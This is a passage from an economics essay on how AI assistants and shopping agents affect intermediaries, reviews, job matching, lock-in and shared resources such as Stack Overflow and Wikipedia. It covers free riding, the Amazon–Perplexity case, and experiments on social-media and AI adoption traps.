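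A charge for each application, like a fee for a public service, favors people who can easily afford it. An unemployed person with a 1% chance at each job may need a hundred attempts, while someone with a job and good contacts needs five. The effect of a charge also depends on what it buys. Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman (2025) ran an experiment with 465,000 employers on an online job platform, in which advertisements moved paying members to the top of search results. Employers gave those members more attention, but overall hiring fell by 0.9%. A platform can earn money by selling priority while making its matches worse.

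Central matching avoids the race and the charge for each message, but it gives one system a great deal of influence over who gets a chance, so even small choices in its design matter. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) tested two procedures on 600 constructed pairs of résumés and jobs. In one, a single language model judged each résumé. In the other, an agent for the candidate and an agent for the employer exchanged evidence first. With GPT-5.5, the exchange raised the share of applications that advanced from 33.3% to 39.3%, but it also caused some that the single model had accepted to be rejected. When firms screen separately, a person whom one firm misjudges can try another, but if a platform makes all the matches, the same mistake can keep that person from every employer there.

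## Brokers and marketplaces that assistants can bypass

A platform that matches people needs an income, usually from commissions or advertising. Like real estate brokers, insurance brokers, hotel booking sites and Amazon, it is an intermediary, a person or firm that brings two sides of a market together. A user whose AI agent can compare offers across the web and contact sellers can bypass the intermediary and deal with a seller directly, or buy through a marketplace without seeing its advertisements.

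The effect on everyone else depends on what the intermediary supplies besides the match.

| Service | What the client gets | What other people get |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled listings | One place to look | A larger choice, because sellers go where the buyers are |
| Vetting | Protection from a dishonest or careless seller | Fewer such sellers in the market |
| Advice | A choice that suits them | Very little |
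| Reviews | Warnings from earlier buyers | The client's own review, if they write one |
| Dispute handling | A refund or a repair | Sellers who behave better because someone might complain |
| Visible prices | A way to compare offers | Knowledge of the going rate, even for people who buy elsewhere |

An assistant can take over the advice without much harm to others, and may advise clients better than a hurried broker. The benefits in the last column are easier to lose, because clients pay for them only as part of a fee they would rather avoid.

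### How free riding works

The best-known statement of the problem is Telser (1960), *Why Should Manufacturers Want Fair Trade?* "Fair trade" then meant that a manufacturer set a minimum price for shops to charge, a practice now called resale price maintenance. *Competitive Resale Price Maintenance in the Absence of Free Riding* (Klein, 2009) uses expensive audio equipment to explain why a manufacturer would stop shops from selling its goods cheaply. One shop pays staff to demonstrate the equipment, while a discount shop offers no demonstrations and can charge less. Customers listen in the first shop and buy in the second, so the first shop pays for demonstrations without making the sale and cuts them back. Customers then lose a service they wanted, and the manufacturer sells less. A minimum price removes the reason to go to the discounter.

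An assistant makes it almost effortless to get information from one business and buy from another. Suppose a broker spends $60,000 a year checking the work of local roofers and publishes a list of the good ones. A thousand households a year use the list, which saves them an average of $150 each in botched repairs. Those who book through the broker pay a $100 fee. Then assistants start reading the list and calling the roofers directly, which avoids the fee.

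| Households that bypass the broker | Broker's profit | Households' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| 40% | $0 | $90,000 |
| 50% | −$10,000 | $100,000 until the checks stop, then $0 |

Until 40% of households have left, bypassing the broker only shifts its profit to the households that leave, but beyond that point the broker loses money. With half the households gone, it would need to charge a fee of $120 to break even, which would give the rest another reason to leave. Each household saves money by bypassing the broker, yet all of them lose when the broker stops checking roofers. The broker could hide the roofers' names until a household pays, but households would then have to pay before they could tell whether the list was useful. But if an agent could check roofers just as well from public records for $10 per household, nobody would need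 the broker.

The main objection is that free riding is often too minor to matter. The legal scholar Robert Pitofsky, whom Klein quotes, pointed out that manufacturers had set minimum prices for boxed candy, pet food and men's underwear, and asked what services the shops were supposed to be providing. Economists working for Levi Strauss argued that discounters relied on other shops' dressing rooms, but those discounters had their own. When the US Supreme Court relaxed its rules on minimum prices in 2007, Justice Stephen Breyer accepted the argument in principle but doubted that free riding often deterred shops from investing. Klein agrees that free riding can't explain many real cases, and defends minimum prices mainly on other grounds.

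According to *The Free Rider Problem, Imperfect Pricing, and the Economics of Retailing Services*, Richard Posner suggested checking whether the retailer provides customer services at all. If it doesn't, a minimum retail price may only protect a cartel of dealers. The same check is useful when a broker complains about AI agents. If the broker does little more than unlock the door, few services would be lost, and clients who avoid the fee may be better off.

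### What agents could change

In *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider how AI agents might alter whole markets. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market shape how people organize business. These costs include finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply.

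Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted first where people already hire someone to act for them. A family may buy a home once a decade from people who deal in homes every day, and an agent that draws on millions of transactions could make up for the family's inexperience. Selling should be easier to delegate than buying, because a seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the size of the windows.

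Agents could also help people who now choose phone contracts that don't fit how they use their phones. But easier searching doesn't guarantee lower prices. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers converge on one price, but this largely didn't happen. Sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. If agents reveal what their users want, sellers can also set a different price for each person. That may suit some buyers, but buyers would then learn less from a posted price about what others pay. The chapter also warns of congestion when everyone's agent contacts everyone.

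Some of the benefits would come from market designs that used to be impractical. In the deferred acceptance method, published in 1962, each applicant proposes to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the best proposals it has room for and rejects the rest, and the rejected applicants try their next choice. When the proposals stop, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. Few markets use the method because it requires everyone to rank a long list of options. An agent might work out most of the ranking from a conversation. Agents could also ask questions that people avoid for fear of how they will look. A job seeker may not want to ask about maternity leave, but if every applicant's agent asked every permitted question, asking would reveal nothing about the applicant.

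The chapter offers a theory rather than measurements, and Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall.

### Do clients lose when human brokers go?

There is very little evidence that clients as a group lose. The free-riding argument shows how they could, but neither Telser's argument nor the chapter on AI agents measures such a loss. A fall in the number of brokers would not by itself show one. If a travel agency closes because of online booking, its former clients may get the same trip for less money, or they may spend a weekend comparing flights and have nobody to call when one is canceled.

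Clients also have good reasons to avoid brokers. Shahidi and colleagues note that human agents often charge a percentage of the transaction, which can be expensive when each side hires someone to outdo the other. A percentage also doesn't fully align the broker's interests with the client's. If a broker gets 3% of the price of a house, and waiting another month would bring $10,000 more, the seller would gain $9,700 and the broker only $300 for a month of extra work. The broker therefore has reason to recommend the first decent offer. Similarly, an insurance broker paid by insurers may favor the policy with the highest commission.

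An AI agent does not need a commission as an incentive, and copying it costs almost nothing. But the company that supplies it may still have a conflict of interest, so clients who leave a biased broker could still get biased advice. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent can draw on better data, but may steer people toward whatever earns the platform most. An independent agent that is free to use may depend on advertising.

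### What travel sites show so far

The largest body of data on shopping assistants comes from Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, which has its own assistant, Wendao. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 million Ctrip users, about 6% of whom had tried Wendao by July 2025. Unusually for an AI tool, Wendao had higher adoption among people over 50 (10.7%) than among those under 24 (4.6%), perhaps because typing a question is easier than working through search filters.

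Wendao mostly seems to complement the platform's ordinary search. In 53% of the trips for which people used both, they went back and forth between them. Of all trips with a chat, 42% involved no hotel search, but this is weak evidence that Wendao replaced search, because only 7% of the chats in that group were about hotels. People more often asked about sights. The study is descriptive, so it can't show what the same people would have done without Wendao. The team's earlier field experiment, from 2025, compared a version of the assistant that reasons before it answers with one that doesn't. It can show which version leads to more purchases on the platform, but not what happens to the platform when people use an outside assistant.

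Outside assistants may send travelers straight to hotels. *The End of Rented Discovery* (2026) put 156 hotel questions to Google's Gemini in March 2026 and recorded its sources. In an extra test of 20 questions about the experience of a stay, 54% of the sources were not booking sites, even though reviews on booking sites could have answered the questions. Gemini's sources don't show where travelers book, and some changed when the researchers repeated a question. But if travelers book directly, the hotel saves the commission and may share the saving with them, while the booking site loses income that helps pay for its listings and reviews.

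### Who will write the reviews?

Product reviews, like answers on Stack Overflow, mainly help strangers. Someone whose agent buys a kettle may never return to the site to review it. The agent can read a thousand reviews before buying, but it doesn't use the kettle, so it can't report from experience that the lid broke after a year.

The closest measured case is the AI summary that some sites place above their reviews. *The Effect of Review Summary* compared the same hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia when one platform introduced summaries. People then wrote fewer and shorter reviews. The drop was concentrated among strongly negative reviews, and average ratings rose. Future guests lost little if reviewers held back because the summary already mentioned their complaint, but warnings may come later when a hotel gets worse. People may write even less when an assistant keeps them off the site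 entirely, but the study doesn't test that.

Summaries also help people who are choosing a hotel now. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports an experiment on the booking site Trip.com in which summaries increased orders, especially when they added new information. The travelers who benefit may therefore be using up a supply of reviews that fewer of them add to.

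Machine-written reviews could fill the gap with worse information. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) found signs of them on a large platform, where the release of more capable models, rather than lower prices, led to more of them. The pattern suggests firms use them more to attack competitors than to praise themselves, although the platform's filters may catch more of the praise. The platform says it flags about 6% of unverified reviews as fake. The study could not estimate the total number of AI reviews.

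Some reviews written with AI come from real customers who only want help with the wording. Using an assistant may make these customers less persuasive, because readers trust such reviews less. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) found that people rated Yelp and Amazon reviews lower when the reviews showed signs of AI, mainly if the writer had no expert badge. In experiments, telling people that AI had written a review had the same effect, whether or not it was true.

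Agents could also make reviewing easier. Six months after a user buys a kettle, their agent could ask whether it still works and post the answer with proof of purchase. This would produce more reports on how long products last, which buyers rarely write today. But marketplaces would have to accept reviews from outside agents, and at least one large marketplace is trying to keep such agents out.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

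The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In October 2025 Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop and complaining that it had "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California provisionally banned the assistant from customers' accounts, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court soon put the ban on hold.

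On August 4 the appeals court overturned the ban. The dispute was over the federal law against computer hacking (Cooley, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*), and the court reasoned that when the assistant carries out a task, the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers (EMARKETER, *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*). The judges wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon asked them to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, 2026, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*), but they refused in September.

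The ruling does not give agents a general right to shop anywhere. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its decision to the facts of the case and returned the case to the lower court. The trial date, set in May, is September 27, 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

Amazon has since changed its approach. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI agent, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon argues that customers have agreed to conditions that forbid unauthorized agents. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

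Shoppers who send an agent to Amazon still buy from Amazon, but they bypass its advertisements. Shepparton News reports that Perplexity said its agents "don't have eyeballs" for all the advertising. According to EMARKETER, Amazon complained that it has to filter out views by AI before it charges advertisers. If advertising income fell, Amazon could raise sellers' fees, and some of the cost would reach people who don't use an agent. But those people might gain if sellers spent less on advertising, and an agent may find a better product than the one whose maker paid for the top position.

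Assistants also bring customers to Amazon. MediaPost's *Amazon Doubled AI-Referred Purchases, Year-Over-Year* reports that purchases following an AI recommendation doubled in a year, though the count includes purchases recommended by Amazon's own assistant, Rufus. Neither this figure nor the court case is evidence that Amazon's listings, reviews or handling of complaints have worsened.

Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, warn that a platform may spend less on keeping its data accurate if it gets nothing for that data, but may limit competition if it can exclude outside agents. If marketplaces can admit only the agents they approve, shoppers may have to rely on each marketplace's own assistant, and a marketplace has little reason to let its assistant mention that another shop sells the same kettle for less.

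## Lock-in: whether people could go back

If shopping agents caused a marketplace to stop getting new reviews, or assistants caused a forum to lose its experts, people might regret the change. Whether they could go back would depend on what was stopping them.

| What people cannot easily leave | What holds them | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
| One particular assistant | Stored memory, default settings, habit | A little effort by one person |
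| Assistants in general | Lost skills, other people's expectations | Practice, and often other people going back too |
| A world without the shared system | The system has closed or its contributors have left | Many contributors returning at about the same time |

A person who can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini may still be unable to write a report without one of them. Even people who can manage without either may find that the forum where they used to ask questions has closed.

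### Changing to another assistant

An assistant that has worked for someone for a year may have stored their allergies, their employer's style rules and the names of their children. A new assistant starts with none of this. In a few minutes, the user can ask the old assistant for a list of what it has stored and give that list to the new one. But the list may be incomplete, and the new assistant still needs access to the user's calendar, email and files. Some people will also keep using whatever assistant came with their phone.

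There is little evidence on how much an assistant's stored memory keeps people from switching. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten heavy users of AI in South Korea after four working days without it. When one of them wanted another point of view, they preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking a person. However, a quick second opinion doesn't require stored memory. A better test would have people do everyday tasks with their old assistant, a new one with their transferred memory, and a new one with no memory of them. If transferring the memory closed most of the gap between the old assistant and the blank one, stored memory would not be much of a barrier to switching.

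For most shared systems, it hardly matters which assistant people use. If someone asks Gemini a question instead of ChatGPT, the question still doesn't appear on a public forum. The choice of assistant matters more for marketplaces, because an assistant company whose users can't easily leave risks less by steering them toward sellers who pay it.

### Keyboards, side streets and buses

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly much faster layout in 1936, so the world seemed stuck with the worse one. The economist Brian Arthur developed a general theory of such cases, which Hila (2026) summarizes in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*. Once most people use a product,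 it can be the better choice for each newcomer even if a rival is superior, because of what people have already learned, the number of other users and the savings from large-scale production.

In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that August Dvorak's keyboard layout is better than QWERTY. The best-known evidence came from a wartime US Navy study in which Dvorak had apparently taken part. In a 1956 government test, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. That test has critics too, but if the two layouts are about equally good, people lose very little by staying with QWERTY. Similarly, the fact that few programmers return to Stack Overflow doesn't show that they are trapped, because they may prefer the assistant.

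Navigation apps show that a technology can harm other people without locking anyone in. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to outside drivers at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them on the way to the George Washington Bridge. The shortcuts saved each driver a few minutes and put the traffic on residents' streets. But the town could respond with signs and fines, and drivers could go back to the main road because it was still there.

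A bus service is more fragile, because it can get worse as it loses riders. If an operator cuts a route from six buses an hour to three, the average wait for people who turn up at random rises from 5 minutes to 10, which may drive more riders away. Researchers disagree about whether ride-hailing companies such as Uber reduce transit ridership. Jonathan Hall, Craig Palsson and Joseph Price estimated in 2018 that Uber raised the ridership of the average US transit agency by about 5% within two years, perhaps because it helps people get to stations and get home late at night. Michael Graehler, Richard Mucci and Gregory Erhardt estimated in 2019 that ride-hailing reduced bus ridership in large US cities by 1.7%, and heavy rail ridership by 1.3%, for each year after it arrived. A new service can therefore take people away from a shared system or bring them to it, as AI Overviews seem to have done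 for Reddit. Even where buses have lost riders, a city can restore the service by paying drivers, whereas a forum has to attract volunteers.

### Students who would pay to get rid of TikTok

People can use a product every day and still wish it did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this wish in dollars among more than 1,000 US college students. The researchers asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A random draw then set the offer, and only students who had asked for no more than that amount could get it. A student who exaggerated could miss out on a good offer, so answering honestly was best.

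The students also named a price for leaving if the researchers also asked all other participants at their university to leave. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to leave together.

| Average user's value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while everyone else stays | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Leaving when the others are also asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
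| All participants leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user is $55 better off on TikTok than being the only one without it, but $24 worse off than if everyone left. Being the only one without it is therefore $79 worse than being on a campus where no one has TikTok. For Instagram, this difference is $53. Economists usually assume that a product doesn't affect people who don't use it, so they would have counted the $55 as a benefit of TikTok. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

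Users disagreed more than the averages show. In the choices about money, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, while 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. A month's break from TikTok may appeal to people who would not want to abolish it forever.

Students also could not be sure that the joint departure would happen. The researchers promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university, according to an earlier draft, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023). On average, students put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even more negatively, so doubts about the offer probably did not cause the result.

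It is less clear whether a joint departure would last. If students no longer wanted TikTok once their friends had left, they would be in a coordination failure, and leaving together would solve it. But about 70% still put a positive value on their own account when the others were also asked to leave. If they would want to rejoin even an empty platform, they are in a social dilemma, and students would return to TikTok. The experiment can't show which is the case, because the students expected only some of the others to leave.

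The researchers asked about navigation apps as a comparison, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without them. This suggests that the students did not simply dislike technology. But people who live on side streets where the apps send commuters might have answered differently.

### Parents who buy AI and would ban it

The closest equivalent for AI is *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. The parents were offered a three-month subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model for their child's education. They said how much they would pay for it if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average offer rose by $1.83 for each additional ten percentage points, so it was about $11, or more than 60%, higher at 80% than at 20%.

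In the main experiment, all parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. A randomly chosen half also read about students who had used AI for a semester and then did nearly 20% worse on quantitative reasoning without it. The warning made these parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their child's skills but had almost no effect on what they would pay. However, it did make them more likely to prefer a world where no students could use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

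Many parents would choose a ban on AI for all children but buy it for their own. This looks like a social dilemma, but peer pressure may explain only part of it. In Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits*, 20% of the parents who supported a ban but allowed AI said they feared their children would fall behind, while more than 70% said AI would help in the short run even though it might do harm later. A parent could allow AI for the second reason even if no other child used it, just as people put off exercise without pressure from their neighbors.

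Schoolwork is also unusually competitive. A student may lose a university place to someone who used AI, but a person who repairs a dishwasher without AI isn't competing with anyone. The result is therefore more relevant to job applications than to help forums. Researchers could test whether programmers are in a similar trap by asking how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, and how much they would pay for all programmers to give it up.

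### When ChatGPT was not available

On March 31, 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked users there for four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization, the daily chance of publishing a software release fell by about half, from around 2.4%, in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Other measures of output did not change significantly, and nothing changed among developers who listed no organization.

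Italians also searched more for tools that hide a user's location and used one of them, Tor, more often, so some of the recovery may have come from people getting around the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, so others could use that instead. The quick recovery therefore doesn't show that developers could work just as well without AI.

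*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for longer. During the four weeks of the ban, the Italian developers produced 6.4% less public code than the trend in the other two countries would suggest. If they had gone back to asking one another for help, they should have posted more reviews, bug reports and discussions. These fell by 2.8%. The fall could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows for a rise of at most about 4%.

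In the month after ChatGPT returned, this public exchange was 9.6% above its level before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues think developers spent some of the time ChatGPT saved them on helping others. If so, the exchange would have fallen clearly during the ban, when they lost that time. The increase was also statistically significant in only one of the four weeks. The increase is weak evidence that assistants lead people to share more, though it fits badly with the idea that they make people share less.

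None of these studies looked at whether Italians went back to Stack Overflow or to search engines. The ban also began when ChatGPT was only four months old, so programmers had hardly had time to lose skills, and Stack Overflow still had plenty of people to answer questions. The same ban today would affect people who have used assistants for years, and they would find Stack Overflow nearly empty if they went back.

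Short outages show how people react when an assistant suddenly fails. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with fresh news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found that small investors made 6.3% fewer trades. Some of them evidently waited instead of getting the information elsewhere. Waiting is sensible if the service will soon be back, but it doesn't show what they would do if it never returned.

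In the South Korean diary study, some participants went back to Google but found it tiring to think of the right search terms. Others accepted lower-quality work, put tasks off until the study was over or gave them up. Participants were reluctant to ask colleagues questions they could have looked up. Two who did ask people found the answers more helpful than AI's, and a third thought colleagues would talk more if the study lasted a year. Participants also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own. Oh et al. had chosen people who depended heavily on AI, and all ten knew they would get it back on the fifth day, so the study is weak evidence about the average user or a permanent change.

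### Skills that people lose or never learn

A forum can't help people who no longer know how to ask a good question or use the answer. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, those who had practiced with unrestricted AI scored 17% lower on a math test taken without AI than students who had never had it. A version that guided students toward the solution without giving it to them did little or no such harm. The damage therefore depends on how people use AI, and a student who has missed some practice can still catch up.

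Losing a skill is different from never having learned it. One participant in the diary study had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and had no great wish to learn, so they have no earlier way of working to go back to. An experienced programmer would probably be slow without ChatGPT for a while and then recover.

Surveys of dependence don't distinguish between people who find AI useful and people who would have trouble giving it up. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most of the software engineers surveyed often thought about using AI at work and planned to use it more. They mainly connected this with getting routine work done faster. People could say the same of any useful tool, so the answers don't show that anyone would have trouble giving up AI.

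### Why people might go on delegating

Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe how such dependence could spread from one person to another. Neither tests its model with data.

Hila considers people who either check an AI's work or accept it with little scrutiny. Careless delegation saves time, but it lets errors into material that others rely on. In Hila's basic version, delegating is better for each person whatever the others do, yet all are worse off when everyone delegates. The paper then describes the value of delegating as

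U(n) = P(n)/C + rn,

where n is the share of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort and r is the benefit of working in the same way as others, for example because colleagues expect the same speed. As more people delegate, errors spread, people become worse at noticing them, and P eventually falls.

Suppose a share n of people delegate their work without checking it. Their work has a quality of 10 − 8n and costs 2. Checking keeps the quality at 10 but costs 4. People who check also gain r(1 − n) from working the same way as others who check, so the result depends on r.

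| Benefit of working like others (r) | Each gets if all check | A lone delegator gets | Each gets if all delegate | A lone checker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |

When r is 2, delegating always yields 0.5 more than checking, which creates a social dilemma. When r is 3, people keep checking if fewer than a quarter delegate, but if more do, everyone ends up delegating, which is a coordination failure. Hila calls the bad outcome "delegation lock-in" and models it as a prisoner's dilemma, the classic social dilemma. But when r is 3, a one-time joint return to checking would be enough to end the lock-in.

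Hila also describes two better outcomes. A lasting minority may keep checking because they want to understand their work or can't risk mistakes. Or institutions may require people to say how they used AI and where their information came from. Small groups can agree on such rules by talking to each other, which is harder for millions of strangers.

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) adds pressure from competitors. People are judged against average output and penalized for falling below it. Suppose someone produces 10 units without AI and 15 with it, and the penalty is half of any shortfall. While nobody uses AI, a person without it gets 10. Once everyone else uses it, the same person gets 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, despite being no worse at the job. The benefit of using AI has risen from 5 to 7.5 because others use it.

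The harm comes from lost ability, which also determines how much people can get out of AI. This pressure alone does no harm, since everyone now produces more. Suppose that ability shrinks by a tenth each year and that a year of unaided work adds 1 unit, which keeps it steady at 10. Someone who starts at that level and delegates everything to AI has an ability of about 6.6 after four years. If AI increases their output by half, they produce 9.8, slightly less than they once produced alone. After seven years their ability is 4.8, and seven years of unaided work would bring it back only to 7.5. Extra practice would speed up the recovery.

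These numbers are for an AI that doesn't improve. If it improved enough over the four years to double a person's output, the same person would produce 13, and a loss of ability might matter only when the AI failed. Meng's model includes such failures, which expose work that people can't check or repair themselves. People in the model also judge the risk by how often they have seen AI fail. If they lower their estimate by a tenth after each year without a failure, it falls from 10% to about 3.5% after ten years. Meanwhile, the real risk has grown because fewer people can cope without AI. Meng acknowledges that people who understood the whole system would not necessarily make this mistake.

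### Which shared systems could start again

There is little evidence that people get locked in to one particular assistant. Some people do depend on assistants in general, and become slower or put off work without them, but nobody has shown that experienced adults can't relearn what they used to do. Researchers have measured the pressure to keep up among parents, and it probably applies to job applicants too. The loss of contributors to shared systems is harder to reverse, because one person who wants the old system back can't restore it alone.

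| Shared system | What remains after people leave | What has to come back |
|---|---|---|
| Public office or court | Staff, budget and legal duties | Nothing, once requests fall or capacity grows |
| Encyclopedia | Articles that anyone may copy | Editors who update them and settle disputes |
| Help forum | Old answers | People who ask and people who answer, at the same time |
| Open-source package | The code | Someone who understands it |
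| Product reviews | Reviews of older products | Buyers who return to write new ones |
| Cover letter as a sign of interest | Very little | A cost that applicants can't avoid by using AI |

Congestion is the easiest of these problems to reverse. North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts received almost a third fewer lawsuits in 2024 than in their record year of 2018, and they did not have to persuade anyone to return. The cover letter's loss of meaning is the hardest to reverse, because it will last as long as every applicant has an assistant, even if most applicants would like the old meaning back.

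A forum can also survive a short interruption. In the summer of 2023, many Reddit communities restricted posting to protest new charges for outside software. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in advice groups rose sharply relative to those in hobby groups during those months, and that the gap then narrowed. This would fit with more of the hobby groups having closed and their members later coming back. But those members had been away for only weeks, and they had left to put pressure on the company rather than because they had found something better.

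Some question-and-answer communities have tried to attract people by promising human answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) studied sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, that banned AI-written posts. After a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% and the average number of answers per question hardly changed, so people must have written more answers. But the share of questions that got an accepted answer within the expected time fell by about 3 percentage points. Some people evidently still want to ask other people, but it is harder to find enough experts to answer them promptly.

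These communities still had experts when they introduced the bans. Stack Overflow received 969 questions in September 2026, about 32 a day across all programming topics. An expert on one language might wait days for a question worth answering, and someone with an urgent problem has little reason to post it where few experts are looking. A few hundred people who agreed to ask and answer questions about a single new tool might have more success than a general appeal to return, because a forum about one tool would need far fewer members to be useful.

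Wikipedia is in a better position because its articles remain useful while it looks for new editors, although new registrations have been falling for years. An abandoned software package also keeps its code, but the reasons for an odd-looking line may be known only to the person who wrote it. If that person has moved on, a new maintainer has to work them out again. An AI agent may be able to do some of this by reading the code and testing changes. If so, the package could be revived with fewer people than it had before.

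## Payments, access rules and redesign as means of prevention

If a programmer who misses the old Stack Overflow started posting every question there, the site would hardly change, and the programmer would mostly wait longer for answers. Refusing to leave achieves just as little, because one member makes no visible difference.

A remedy therefore has to change what staying or leaving is worth to many people at once. In the first forum example, leaving is worth 4 − 3x more than staying, where x is the share of members who stay. While the forum is full, a reward of slightly more than 1 per member is enough to keep everyone there. Once it is empty, the first people to return need a reward of more than 4. Prevention is much cheaper than revival, but someone has to pay for it while users are still satisfied and the harm is hard to see.

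Public offices can change this balance of costs and benefits with fees and identity checks, and marketplaces can do so by charging for messages. Paying maintainers can do the same for open-source software. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, less precise advice or better pooling of knowledge would also help. Websites can charge AI companies for copying their text or refuse them access, and developers can redesign assistants to contribute to the shared systems they use.

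### Selling fast access to free articles

Anyone may copy Wikipedia's articles, even for profit, provided they credit the source and keep adapted versions under the same license. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore can't charge AI companies for the text. It instead sells faster delivery of larger volumes, in a form that computers can process easily, through a paid service called Wikimedia Enterprise. Google has been a customer since 2022. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers too, according to *Wikipedia Strikes Historic AI Revenue Deals with Tech Giants on 25th Anniversary*, but it did not disclose what they pay. Domain-b's *Wikimedia Foundation Signs Paid AI Data Access Deals With Microsoft, Meta, Amazon* notes that customers get no control over the articles. In an interview carried by Newsday, co-founder Jimmy Wales was happy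 for AI companies to train on Wikipedia but thought they should "chip in" for the costs they cause.

Enterprise brought in $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, up from $3.4 million the year before. The $8.3 million was about 4% of the Foundation's revenue, which implies a total of roughly $200 million. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* reports that the Foundation's revenue rose by $20 million that year, and Enterprise's growth explains only about a quarter of the increase. By mid-2025 there was no sign of the fall in income that many Wikipedians fear. If the Foundation's other revenue fell by 5%, about as much as AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia, it would lose about $10 million, more than Enterprise earned.

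If a company can collect and clean up Wikipedia's pages itself for $2 million a year, it won't pay much more than that for Enterprise. The Foundation can charge more if it makes unpaid copying harder, and The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation now slows down certain scrapers. Slowing them too much would hurt researchers and small AI companies that can't afford to pay, and would leave Google and Microsoft with less competition. The Foundation still offers free bulk copies of the articles, which protects these smaller users but also limits what it can charge the large ones.

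It is harder to say whether money can replace readers who might have become volunteers. Henner's figures for 2025 imply about one new registration per 73,000 page views on Wikimedia's sites. At that rate, the 100 million monthly visits that English Wikipedia lost to AI Overviews in 2024 would have led to about 1,400 registrations a month, less than 1% of the total. The estimate is crude because one visit can include several page views, and someone who only wants to look up a date is probably less likely than average to register. But it suggests that Wikipedia had not yet lost many newcomers directly to the overviews.

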